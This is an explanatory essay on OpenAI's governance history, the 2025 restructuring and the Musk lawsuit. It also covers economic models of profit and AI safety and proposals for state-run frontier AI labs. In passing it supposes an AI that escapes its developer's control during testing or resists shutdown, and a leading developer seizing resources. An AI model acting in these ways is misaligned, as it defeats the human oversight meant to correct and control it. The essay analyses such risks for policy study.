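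He was right about the legal position. But licences were meant to pay for the next round of research, so each refusal would cost more as OpenAI's spending grew. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). That is about 340 times the $38 million that Musk had donated over several years.

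The board could also decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, which Microsoft's licence did not cover. If the board had declared AGI, it would have cut off OpenAI's largest investor from the company's most valuable product.

### The board dismisses Altman

By November 2023 the charity had six directors. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy at Georgetown University. On Friday 17 November these three and Sutskever dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. Brockman resigned the same day.

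The directors first put Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, in charge. Over the weekend investors and senior staff pressed for Altman's return. Talks failed, and on Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Within hours Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever also signed it and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

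OpenAI announced late on Tuesday that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the software executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined him.

The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they could not make the staff stay. Many employees were about to sell some of their equity in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value at the start of the year. Somebody with $3 million of equity at that price could expect to lose most of it if the company collapsed. Money may not have been the main motive, since many of the staff admired Altman and the board had told them almost nothing, but it gave them another reason to support him.

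Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to leave believable. According to their letter, Microsoft had promised a job to everyone at OpenAI. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to the technology OpenAI had already built. If the directors had held out, much the same people would probably have continued much the same work for a company with ordinary shareholders, while the charity owned what was left.

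The letter also claimed that the board had told OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". A charity whose duty is to humanity could have good reason to close a dangerous developer, though Altman's supporters found the statement outrageous. But closing the company makes sense only if that ends the danger, and in this case the danger would have moved to Microsoft. Directors who cared only about the mission might therefore have given in, because by refusing they would have kept all their legal powers but had less influence over AGI than before.

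Nobody knows how many employees would really have gone. The directors gave way before they found out.

### Too little power, or badly used?

Some people conclude from this that nonprofit control cannot hold against money. Others conclude that this particular board handled things badly.

The board made mistakes. It gave Microsoft almost no warning, had no settled successor and offered the staff no evidence. A review by the law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI's new board commissioned, found that the old directors had acted within their discretion but had hurried, without a full inquiry, and had not expected to destabilise the company. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. Toner later gave the explanation that the board had withheld. She said that Altman had kept information from the directors for years, and that they had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Publishing this on the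 Friday might at least have divided the staff.

Good preparation probably would not have removed the problem. However well the directors had explained themselves, the employees would still have had their equity at stake and Microsoft would still have had the computers and the licence. The directors of an ordinary company can also lose to a popular founder, but they usually want the same thing as their investors. A charity controls a company so that it can overrule the investors when necessary, so it has to expect their opposition and plan for it. OpenAI's founders had given the directors the legal means to overrule investors, but no independent source of money, computing power or staff loyalty to help them survive the consequences.

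The episode is also a poor test of what would happen if a board tried to delay a dangerous release, which is the case that worries people most. According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. If a board only delayed a release, the staff would keep their jobs, their chief executive and probably most of their wealth, so they would have less reason to revolt.

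### The plan to end the charity's control

In October 2024 investors put another $6.6 billion into OpenAI, on terms that let them ask for their money back if it did not convert to a for-profit company within two years. The following spring SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, reserved the right to reduce its planned investment to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. These investors had no vote on the charity's board, but OpenAI could lose billions of dollars if the board refused to restructure.

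In December 2024 OpenAI said that it again needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors at this scale wanted conventional equity and "less structural bespokeness". Under its plan, the company would become a public benefit corporation and run the business. The charity would receive shares, which OpenAI said would make it one of the best-resourced charities in history, and would spend the money on causes such as health care, education and science. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), OpenAI's lawyers defended its earlier change of form similarly at Musk's trial, saying it had to restructure to compete in the expensive race against Google DeepMind.

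The claim that donations would have fallen short is hard to dispute. Nobody has shown that donors would have paid for research on this scale, and Brockman had found in 2018 that people were much keener to invest than to give. But OpenAI needed that much money because it wanted to stay at the front. A charity that studied the safety of other people's models would have needed far less. OpenAI's reply, which dates back to the Charter, was that only a leading developer could influence how AGI turned out. The argument from cost depends on that claim being right.

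In April 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, several former OpenAI employees and others asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. Their letter, "Not For Private Gain", argued that the charity existed to make sure AGI benefited humanity, not to raise money for good causes. The charity's most important asset was therefore its control over a company that might build AGI, and no payment could make up for losing it. If the charity sold control of a leading AI developer, it could not afford to buy that position again, whereas a hospital that sells its building can buy another one.

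The signatories also pointed out that the charity's directors owed their duty to the mission, and that the attorneys general could enforce that duty on the public's behalf. In a public benefit corporation, the directors' duty would be divided between the mission and shareholders' interests, and mostly only shareholders could sue to enforce it. OpenAI said that its safeguards deterred investors. The signatories saw this as no reason to remove them, since the founders had created the safeguards to stop investors from having the final say.

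PYMNTS's *Judge Lets OpenAI's Harassment Claims Against Musk Proceed* recalled that Musk offered $97.4 billion for the charity early in 2025. The board refused, but after such a public bid OpenAI would have found it awkward to give the charity much less in compensation.

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the charity would keep control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and California's, Rob Bonta. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. Jennings had been reviewing the plan since October 2024, and OpenAI wanted a statement that she would not object.

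### What the foundation gave up and what it received

The settlement followed at the end of October 2025. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's description of its structure, published with the deal, the foundation received 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation will receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Later sales of new shares would reduce these percentages.

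OpenAI removed the profit cap. Altman said the cap had made sense when one AGI developer looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many. It would also have begun to limit the early investors' returns. Under the cap, an early investment of $10 million could return at most $1 billion, which was only 0.2% of what OpenAI was worth by then.

Whether the foundation gained or lost depends on how well OpenAI does. Suppose the old caps would have entitled investors and staff to a total of $1 trillion (an invented figure) before the charity received anything.

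| Total value to be shared | Charity's part under the caps | Charity's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The table leaves out the extra shares and any dilution. The foundation is better off if OpenAI becomes merely a very large company, but much worse off if OpenAI takes over a large part of the world's paid work, the outcome the founders designed the cap for.

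For the foundation's powers, the most detailed source is the agreement that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025). OpenAI promised that:

- the foundation alone will appoint the company's directors, and can remove them;
- the company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets, or (with an exception for some acquisitions) create other shares that vote on directors;
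- on safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and may not consider shareholders' financial interests;
- the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require precautions and even halt a release, including when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it;
- the chair of that committee, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, will not sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings.

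The rule about safety goes further than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation. In the earlier example of a risky release worth $20 billion, directors who followed the rule could not consider the $20 billion at all. The rule's effect depends heavily on which decisions they treat as matters of safety. Releasing a dangerous model clearly is one, but moving computing power from safety research to a popular product could pass as ordinary business.

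OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft changed at the same time. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing, while OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of computing from Microsoft. The charity's board had been able to end some of Microsoft's rights by deciding alone that OpenAI had reached AGI. Now a panel of independent experts would have to verify any such claim.

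### How much the foundation could do with its powers

The two attorneys general won more than most observers had expected a year earlier. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware praised the result for keeping a nonprofit in control while giving the company the flexibility to compete (*Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025).

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control of the company was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values. Altman's dismissal is a partial counterexample, since the directors did try to impose their judgement, but they failed and lost their seats, so it does little to help OpenAI's case.

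The written terms also have gaps. OpenAI promised that within a year two of the foundation's directors, including Kolter, would stay off the company's board, so all the others may sit on both. A director who has voted for a release on the company's board is unlikely to vote to overrule it on the foundation's. To address this, the California agreement provides for annual training on the directors' separate duties, given partly by the company's own compliance officer.

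The agreement also gives the foundation the "sole" power to appoint directors, but does not use that word about removing them, so other shareholders could have a right to remove them too. Most of the foundation's rights last only while it holds a special class of share, which its board can give up. The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or of the company's mission. This would give the attorney general time to go to court, but the agreement does not give him a veto.

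So the foundation's independence depends largely on the attorneys general. California's attorney general can hire experts at the foundation's expense to review major transactions, and OpenAI agreed to make senior managers available to meet his office every quarter. But both attorneys general are elected officials with many other responsibilities. OpenAI also gave California a reason to be accommodating by agreeing to keep its headquarters in the state, subject to its directors' duties.

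### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk first sued in February 2024, withdrew the case in June and filed a new one in August, according to Fortune (2025). He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust by using money given for a public purpose for something else. He also claimed they had unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped. He wanted the court to make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's foundation, remove Altman and Brockman, and undo the for-profit company.

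The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The law allowed three years for the claim of breach of trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal. Musk had sued in August 2024, so the court used cutoff dates of August 2021 and August 2022, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Musk said he had understood the full extent of OpenAI's transformation only in 2023. OpenAI replied that someone so close to its early workings should have known much sooner.

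The jury was advisory, so the decision belonged to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. She accepted the verdict at once and said that substantial evidence supported it. That evidence concerned whether the claims were filed in time. Under the verdict form, jurors had to skip the questions about the defendants' conduct if they found that a claim was filed too late, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary. No court has therefore decided whether OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk was wrong to say afterwards that "there is no question" it had done so, and it is also wrong to cite the verdict as approval of OpenAI's conversion.

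At trial, OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had wanted a for-profit company himself, provided he controlled it. The 2017 emails support them, since he asked for initial control and his co-founders refused. In early 2018, according to International Business Times Australia, he proposed either taking a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or merging OpenAI into Tesla, and they refused again. By the time he sued, he owned a competitor, xAI.

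All this damages Musk's claim to be defending the charity. It does not show that the charity's later directors kept to its purpose, because a donor's hypocrisy does not release them from their duty. It is also evidence about premise 4, because by 2017 none of the main founders believed that donations alone could pay for what they wanted to build, even though they disagreed bitterly about who should be in charge.

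### The appeal and the stock market listing

Musk said on the day of the verdict that he would appeal, and some headlines reported that he already had. He could not normally appeal yet, because his antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft and OpenAI's counterclaims against him were undecided. On 19 May he asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. Mondaq, which followed the case until at least 10 August, found that she had not entered one and that he had not filed a notice of appeal. On 26 November Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that he had said he would appeal.

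Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult, according to Fortune (2026). Higher courts are reluctant to overturn findings of fact, and when Musk should have known about the conversion is largely a question of fact. In July she appointed a mediator to try to settle everything that remained. A separate antitrust case, which Musk's companies brought in Texas over the use of ChatGPT on iPhones, does not concern the charity and is due for trial on 15 March 2027.

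On 8 June 2026, three weeks after the verdict, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026) reported. It later postponed the listing, and in November Brockman said he thought OpenAI would be ready in 2027, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI was trying to raise about $30 billion, at a valuation that could exceed $1.4 trillion, before Anthropic's shares went on sale.

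If the California terms stay in force, people who buy OpenAI's shares will need the foundation's agreement to elect directors. But they will be able to sell their shares, and a falling share price would hurt employees who hold stock and make it harder for the company to raise money later. The foundation would also lose money, because its main asset is its stake in OpenAI. With 26% of a company worth $1.4 trillion, it would lose about $36 billion if it blocked a release and the share price fell by a tenth.

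### Whether a charity can keep control

OpenAI's founders easily managed the first part of premise 4, putting a charity in charge, since in 2015 OpenAI had nothing valuable to take. The charity's control weakened as the company became valuable, because its staff, computing power and money increasingly depended on people who expected a return.

Investors gave OpenAI $13 billion while a charity had full control of it and their profits were capped, so the history does not show that investors will refuse to fund a company under a charity's control. In 2024 OpenAI said investors needed a more conventional structure, and its plan would have ended the charity's control. After the attorneys general intervened, OpenAI removed the profit cap but kept the charity in control, and investors valued the company at $852 billion in the spring of 2026. Either the charity's control was never the main obstacle,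 or investors had seen what happened in November 2023 and no longer thought the charity would use its control. The valuation fits both explanations, but the second would be much worse for premise 4.

OpenAI's board had accepted a plan to end the charity's control, but officials in Delaware and California, who had the power to object, got it changed. This is the clearest support for the premise. A charity-controlled developer with a less attentive regulator might have completed the original plan. A charity's control therefore seems more likely to last where a state is willing to enforce it, which makes it a less independent alternative to state control than its supporters might like.

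OpenAI's history alone cannot establish what would happen to a charity that never gave its staff equity or relied on a single supplier of computing power. Such a charity would have been harder to push aside, but by the founders' own estimates it could not have afforded to compete. The OpenAI foundation's committee can now lawfully stop a release that the company wants. Stopping one against the wishes of the management, the staff and the investors would be stronger evidence of its control, provided its directors were still in office a month later.

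## 2019 to 2026: what economic models say about profit and safety

If OpenAI's foundation stopped a release, other companies could still sell something similar. The effect of the foundation's caution would therefore depend on how developers compete and whether customers reward safety. Several economic models published since 2019 address this. Their conclusions about profit differ, largely because they are based on different assumptions about the kind of harm involved.

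### When companies have reason to be careful

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, which Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield wrote at OpenAI in 2019, begins with the reasons a profit-seeking company has to make safe products. Customers who can tell that a product is dangerous will pay less for it or refuse to buy it. Accidents also hurt a company's reputation, courts make it compensate victims, and regulators may fine it or tighten the rules for its whole industry. A company that expects to be in business for a long time will take all of this into account.

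Each of these incentives depends on conditions that AI may not meet, even apart from external costs and customers who can't judge a product's safety. Waiting to see which models fail is a bad way for customers to choose if a single failure could be catastrophic. Developers don't fully understand their own systems, so a company may honestly underestimate the danger. Some of the people harmed may not be born yet, so they can't sue. Regulators would need detailed technical knowledge, and companies can move to countries with looser rules.

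Sudden progress would weaken the incentives further. A developer that jumped years ahead of its competitors might gain more from undermining them or seizing resources than from pleasing customers, and the courts might be too slow to stop it.

Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit, though they do not believe it. They do this mostly to study a worst case, since a company's other motives, such as wanting to help people, usually favour caution. They also warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can help make them so.

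### How competition undercuts caution

A race can outweigh these incentives. Askell and colleagues describe it as a game between two companies. With invented payoffs, it might look like this:

| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 2, B gets 12 |
| **A is careless** | A gets 12, B gets 2 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

Whatever B does, A gains 2 by being careless, and the same is true for B. So both are careless and get 4, when they could have had 10.

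Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make it more likely that both will be careful:

- each company trusts the other to be careful;
- both gain a lot if both are careful;
- a company loses little by being careful alone;
- a company gains little by being careless alone;
- both lose a lot if both are careless.

In the table above, trust would not be enough to make both companies careful, because each earns more by being careless even if its rival is careful. But if the only careless company earned 8 instead of 12, a company would choose to be careful whenever it thought its rival was more than 50% likely to do the same. A penalty for carelessness is more reliable, because if courts or regulators took 3 from any careless company, both would be careful even if neither trusted the other.

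Drug companies don't generally race to the bottom on safety, even though being first with a drug is valuable. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and the market already make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. Drug companies still compete for profit, but they all have to meet a minimum safety standard.

Companies sometimes try to set such a standard themselves. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects plants for the nuclear industry, and observers generally consider it more successful than Responsible Care, a similar programme in the chemical industry. One possible reason is that the institute has an agreement with the government's nuclear regulator, which can impose sanctions. If so, AI companies' promises to one another would also work better if someone could enforce them.

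Real companies make these choices repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier because a company that cheats can expect retaliation. But they may be unable to tell whether a competitor is keeping its word, and a company might neglect safety without realising it. Askell and colleagues also assume that being first is valuable, though they acknowledge research that finds late entrants often do better, partly because they can learn from the leader. If that were true of AI, companies would have less reason to rush.

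A later paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the industry's total resources are fixed, splitting them among more companies shifts resources towards speed and makes disaster more likely. Above a critical market size, companies race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

The University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy describes a model with the same result. The school's Wioletta Dziuda says companies would behave this way "because other firms are racing." A disaster would hurt every company, whichever one caused it, so a company can't escape the danger by dropping out of the race.

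Suppose a disaster would cost each of two companies $100 billion, and a working AGI would be worth $60 billion to whichever builds it first. If both race, the chance of disaster is 50%, and each company expects to lose $35 billion. If one drops out while the other continues, the chance falls to 40%, but the company that dropped out expects to lose $40 billion because it has given up the prize. So neither wants to drop out on its own, even though both would be better off if nobody raced. If the prize were only $30 billion, each company would expect to lose $42.5 billion by racing, so dropping out would be the better choice.

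A believable promise to stop could also end this race. If one company knows the other has stopped, it expects to lose $4 billion by continuing alone (a 60% chance of gaining $60 billion, minus a 40% chance of losing $100 billion), so it should stop too. The promise works here because a disaster would cost each company more than AGI would earn it. UChicago Harris similarly reports that a company can sometimes slow its competitors down, and leave everyone better off, by convincingly committing to a safer pace. In the 2013 race model, by contrast, a leader that slows down too much can lose to a less careful rival.

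### Gans's model of a charity competing with a company

After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, the economist Joshua Gans asked whether a socially minded developer could ever have kept harmful AGI out of use. In *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?* (2025), he concluded that it could not, even assuming that the dangers of AGI are real, that a safe version is possible, and that some funders would give up profit to develop it.

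A blog post by Gans, *Would OpenAI's High-Minded Goals have ever worked?*, explains the reasoning without the mathematics. There are two kinds of developer. One is socially minded and wants as little unrestricted AGI in use as possible, but it has to cover its costs. (It is called "the charity" below, though its legal form makes no difference.) The other is a company that wants profit. AGI comes in a safe version and an unrestricted version, and some customers will pay more for the unrestricted one while others don't care which they get. The order of events is:

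1. The charity and the company decide how hard to push to develop AGI first.
2. Whichever comes second decides whether to pay for developing its own.
3. Every developer that has AGI chooses which versions to sell and at what price.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Each of 100 customers would pay $50 for the safe version. The 60 ordinary customers would also pay $50 for the unrestricted version, while the 40 keen customers would pay $90 for it. Supplying another customer costs nothing.

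A company with no competitors would sell the safe version for $50 and the unrestricted version for $90, and earn $6,600. It offers the safe version to charge keen customers more without losing the ordinary ones. A charity with no competitors would sell only the safe version and earn $5,000. The company therefore has more to gain from developing AGI first and can afford to spend more on it, so Gans expects it to win the race.

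### Why the charity cannot displace the unrestricted version

If the charity and the company both sold a safe version, they would undercut each other until it was almost free. The company could then charge keen customers only $40 for the unrestricted version, because that is how much more it is worth to them than the safe one. So the company stops selling the safe version to avoid the price war.

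This gives it a stronger reason to push the unrestricted version. When it sold both, persuading an ordinary customer to switch brought in nothing extra. Now that customer would otherwise buy from the charity, so the company gains the whole price. If the charity sets its price and the company responds, the results are:

| Charity's price for the safe version | Company's best price for the unrestricted version | Customers using the unrestricted version | Charity's income |
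|---|---|---|---|
| No charity in the market | $90 | 40 | none |
| $40 | just under $40 | 100 | $0 |
| $25 | $65 | 40 | $1,500 |
| $0 | $40 | 40 | $0 |
| Pays each customer just over $40 | none that avoids a loss | 0 | a loss of just over $4,000 |

If the charity charges $40, it makes things worse, because the company cuts its price and sells the unrestricted version to everybody. If the charity charges $25 or less, it keeps the ordinary customers, but they would have used a safe version anyway. To win over the keen customers, the charity has to pay everyone, because it can't tell the keen customers from the ordinary ones.

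Gans reaches the same conclusion about the real OpenAI. If OpenAI priced a safe AGI too high to compete, nothing would change. If it set a competitive price, the rival company would lower its own prices and more people would use unrestricted AGI. In the 2023 working paper, *Can Socially-Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?*, Gans wrote that a socially minded developer has "neither the incentive nor ability" to reduce the use of unrestricted products once it competes with companies. In the published version, he made the weaker claim that it could do so only at "a prohibitive financial cost". The last row of the table fits the published wording better, since a charity with enough money to lose could succeed.

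### What would change the result

Entering the market first would help the charity only if the company then stayed out. In the example, the company can earn $1,600 from keen customers even if the charity gives its product away. If developing AGI costs the company $1,500, it will enter whatever the charity does. The charity can foresee this, so it has little reason to hurry, and the company probably enters first.

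If developing AGI costs $3,000, the charity can keep the company out because it could respond to a new competitor by charging $25, which would limit the company's income to $2,600. With no competitor, the charity could charge $50, cover its own development costs and supply everyone with safe AGI. So the result depends on how much it would cost a second developer to follow the first. Gans thinks the second would probably find it worthwhile to enter.

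A law against the unrestricted version would make a bigger difference. Suppose a company had to pay $45 for every customer who used that version. A keen customer would bring in $45 after the charge, compared with $50 for the safe version, so even a company with no competitors would sell only the safe one. The law would achieve what the charity couldn't, without changing who owned the company. But it would need to cover every seller, because a developer abroad could still serve the 40 keen customers.

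The result also changes if fewer customers want the unrestricted version. With 10 keen customers instead of 40, a charity that arrived first could hold the company's income to $440 by charging $4, and the company would stay out even if development cost only $1,500. If every customer preferred the safe version, the company would have no reason to sell anything else. But customers mostly pay for their own safety. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack is a keen customer because the unrestricted version could help him harm others, and he won't pay extra for a model that refuses.

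Gans measures harm by how widely people use unrestricted AGI. This measure works for misuse by customers, but less well for an AI that escapes its developer's control during testing, before anyone has bought it. In that case prices hardly matter, and the danger depends on how many developers are trying to build AGI and how careful they are.

Gans concluded that the dispute on OpenAI's board was not important for the future of AGI, and that lasting safety probably needed a global project run by governments. His model supports the view that a charity can do little while companies remain free to sell what they like, but it doesn't include a government, so it gives no evidence that a government would be more careful. He also thought socially minded developers might make it slightly easier for companies to offer safe products. A charity could do that through research, without trying to reach AGI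 first.

### Tsoy's model of safety that pays

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (October 2026), by Nikita Tsoy of the INSAIT institute in Sofia, presents a model that is more favorable to profit-seeking. In this model, accidents cost companies money, so companies gain by preventing them. One provider sells access to its AI model to several competing businesses. Tsoy's example is travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking.

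The provider first decides how much data to collect for safety training, then negotiates a fee with each business separately. Each business can add its own safety training before deciding how much to sell. More data makes accidents rarer, but each addition helps less than the one before.

A business with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking customers from its competitors. Those customers are a gain for the business but not for the industry as a whole, so businesses spend more on safety than they would to maximise their joint profit. According to Tsoy's formulas, five businesses with moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) would use about 53% more safety data for their models than would maximise their joint profit, if doubling that data halves the avoidable cost of accidents.

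They may still spend too little. If customers' gains from cheaper products also count, the businesses in the same case choose about 3% less data than would be best. That figure omits any direct harm that accidents do to customers. Adding competitors can also reduce what each business spends on safety, because each earns less.

In the basic model, the provider pays nothing when an accident happens. It invests in safety only because businesses will pay higher fees for a safer AI model, and it has to share the benefit with them. Suppose the provider gets half of the benefit through a flat subscription fee and has to quadruple its data to double the data's usefulness to the businesses. It then collects only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry, as long as the businesses still do some training themselves. The businesses would all gain by jointly paying the provider to do more,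 but each negotiates alone.

In that situation the businesses make up the whole shortfall. The chatbots end up equally safe, but the industry spends more than it needed to. This is reassuring if the danger is bad legal advice, which a travel agency can train its own chatbot to avoid, but much less so if the danger is a model that resists shutdown, which the agency could hardly fix.

Tsoy considers only lesser harms such as misinformation, toxic output and misuse, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to catastrophes. In the model, accidents grow in proportion to use and fall predictably with more data, but a catastrophe might happen only once, with no record of similar accidents to learn from. Harm to outsiders affects the businesses' decisions only if it damages their reputation or leads to penalties.

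### Repairing the incentives without changing the owner

If companies are careless because other people bear the harm, one answer is to make the companies pay for it. Under strict liability, a company has to compensate the people it harms even if it took reasonable care, so victims do not need to prove negligence.

In Tsoy's model, safety doesn't depend on how the law divides existing liability between the provider and the businesses. If the provider has to pay more, it passes the cost on through higher fees. New liability increases safety spending if training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, it may reduce safety spending because it makes the whole trade less profitable.

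The usual reply is that no company can pay for a catastrophe. Strict liability makes it easier for victims to win in court, but it doesn't give the company more money to pay them. The earlier example of a $1 trillion company that risks causing $10 trillion of harm already assumes that the company would lose everything in a disaster, so strict liability would not change its decision.

Compulsory insurance could help because the insurer would also have money at stake. Cristian Trout, who examines this idea in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, has an interest in the subject because he works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, though he says the company did not fund the article. Insurers can charge riskier companies more, inspect them, refuse to cover them and pay for safety research. But insurance also creates moral hazard, meaning that a company has less reason to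 be careful when somebody else will pay. Insurance makes companies safer only if the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect.

Trout thinks insurance could help most with catastrophic accidents that harm people other than customers, because customers do little to discourage these. He recommends a law that requires AI developers to insure against catastrophes but not routine accidents. Ideally, the major developers would jointly own a single specialised insurer that covers them. Each would then have a reason to watch the others, because it would share the cost of their accidents. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned. He doubts that a suitable insurer would appear unless the law required one.

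If the company in the earlier example had to insure against another $1 trillion of harm at a fair price, the highest risk at which a release would still be profitable would fall from 2% to 1%. Lowering it to society's limit of 0.2% would require $9 trillion of cover. Anthropic has warned that one catastrophe could exceed the capacity of the whole insurance industry, so insurance would probably bring the company's limit closer to society's but not all the way. The price also has to reflect the true risk. If the insurer believed that a 1% risk was only 0.1%, it would charge $1 billion instead of $10 billion for the extra $1 trillion of cover, and the company would still go ahead with the release.

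Licensing doesn't depend on whether a company could compensate anybody after a disaster, because the company needs an official body's permission before it releases a model. A licensing authority that refused every release with more than a 0.2% chance of disaster would make the right decision in this example, however little money the company had. The argument that no company can pay for a catastrophe is therefore strong against liability, weaker against insurance, and hardly affects licensing. Askell and colleagues suggest that if AI advances in sudden jumps, checks before release may work better than lawsuits after an accident.

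Tsoy also finds that minimum safety standards never reduce total investment in safety, though standards that are too strict can drive the provider out of the market. This result assumes that regulators can measure safety and enforce the standard perfectly. A licensing authority would have to tell a 0.2% risk from a 2% risk, and there is no established way to do that. Public ownership would give officials better access to a developer's staff and systems, but they still couldn't get a risk estimate that the developer's own staff were unable to make. A licence that applies only to releases wouldn't cover accidents during training and testing, so the authority would need powers over those stages too. A developer might also move abroad to avoid the rules, although a state that took over its own AI companies would still face foreign ones.

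### When profit lowers safety

In these models, profit encourages safety when customers can recognise a safer product and would themselves suffer from an unsafe one, or when a company has to pay for the harm it causes and can afford to. Competition then improves safety, as it does among Tsoy's travel agencies, unless being first is valuable enough to make skimping on safety worthwhile.

Profit lowers safety when most of the harm falls on outsiders, when the possible damages exceed the company's assets, or when customers will pay extra for the more dangerous product. A provider may also do too little safety work if its customers keep most of the benefit. A larger prize can also lead companies to stay in a race that they would all prefer to end.

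Most catastrophes would meet several of the conditions under which profit lowers safety, so premise 2 is much more convincing for catastrophes than for everyday mistakes that annoy paying customers. The models are less helpful on premise 3. Only Gans's model includes a developer whose aims differ from a company's, and that developer fails because the company can still sell the unrestricted version. In his model, a law that made that version unprofitable would work under either kind of owner.

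## 2023 to 2026: proposals to give frontier AI to states, alliances or nonprofits

Gans thought that lasting safety would probably need a global project run by governments, but he did not design one. Others began designing such projects in 2023, after ChatGPT had drawn a lot of money and talent into AI. Their proposals differ on who would own the project, who would decide what it builds, and what would happen to companies that wanted to continue on their own.

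### One laboratory for the world

In April 2023 the Financial Times published *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, an essay by Ian Hogarth, an investor who had backed more than 50 AI start-ups. Hogarth used "God-like AI" to mean a superintelligent computer that learns by itself and can transform the world around it. He described a thought experiment called the Island, in which experts could work on such systems only inside a highly secure facility cut off from outside networks. Governments would outlaw every other attempt. A system could leave the Island for commercial use only once it was provably safe. Companies elsewhere could keep selling narrower AI under rules like those for new medicines.

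Hogarth cited CERN, the European physics laboratory, as a precedent. He said that giving potentially dangerous research to an intergovernmental organisation had removed the profit motive from it. He wanted governments to turn the AI companies into something similar, although he owned shares in Anthropic. He did not say who would own the Island, vote on its work or pay for it.

He wrote that money was driving the race for now, but he thought developers also took such risks because they believed success would be hugely good for humanity, thought the result would be better if their own organisation was in control, and wanted a place in history. A government that took over the laboratories would remove the pressure from investors, but the same scientists might still have these other motives.

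The comparison with CERN also has a weakness, because the Island would need a ban on competitors, which CERN has never needed. Nobody else has a good enough reason to pay for a collider as large as CERN's, but companies can afford to build frontier AI and expect to profit from it.

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) worked out how such a ban might operate. Under a treaty, MAGIC would be the only organisation in the world allowed to train AI with more than a set amount of computation, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps). They suggested a limit of 10^24 FLOP, about what the largest model of 2022 had used, according to Hogarth's figures. Companies could train smaller models, but if a model exceeded a second, lower threshold, they would have to report to their governments and accept audits. Specialised systems, such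 as those for reading medical scans or detecting fraud, could continue as before.

To keep rivals out, member states would make cloud-computing companies refuse any training run above the limit. These companies already track the size of their customers' runs. Members would also keep a register of advanced chips and stop selling chips and chip-making equipment to countries that stayed outside the treaty or broke it.

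MAGIC would start with models about as capable as the best existing ones and look for designs that people could understand and limit. It would build a more capable model only after proving the last one safe, and would pause if it could not. *Taking control* (2023), which also proposes MAGIC, adds that a worldwide cap on computing would let the laboratory work without being drawn into a race. The 2013 race model supports this, because if a ban really left only one team, that team could choose total safety and still finish first.

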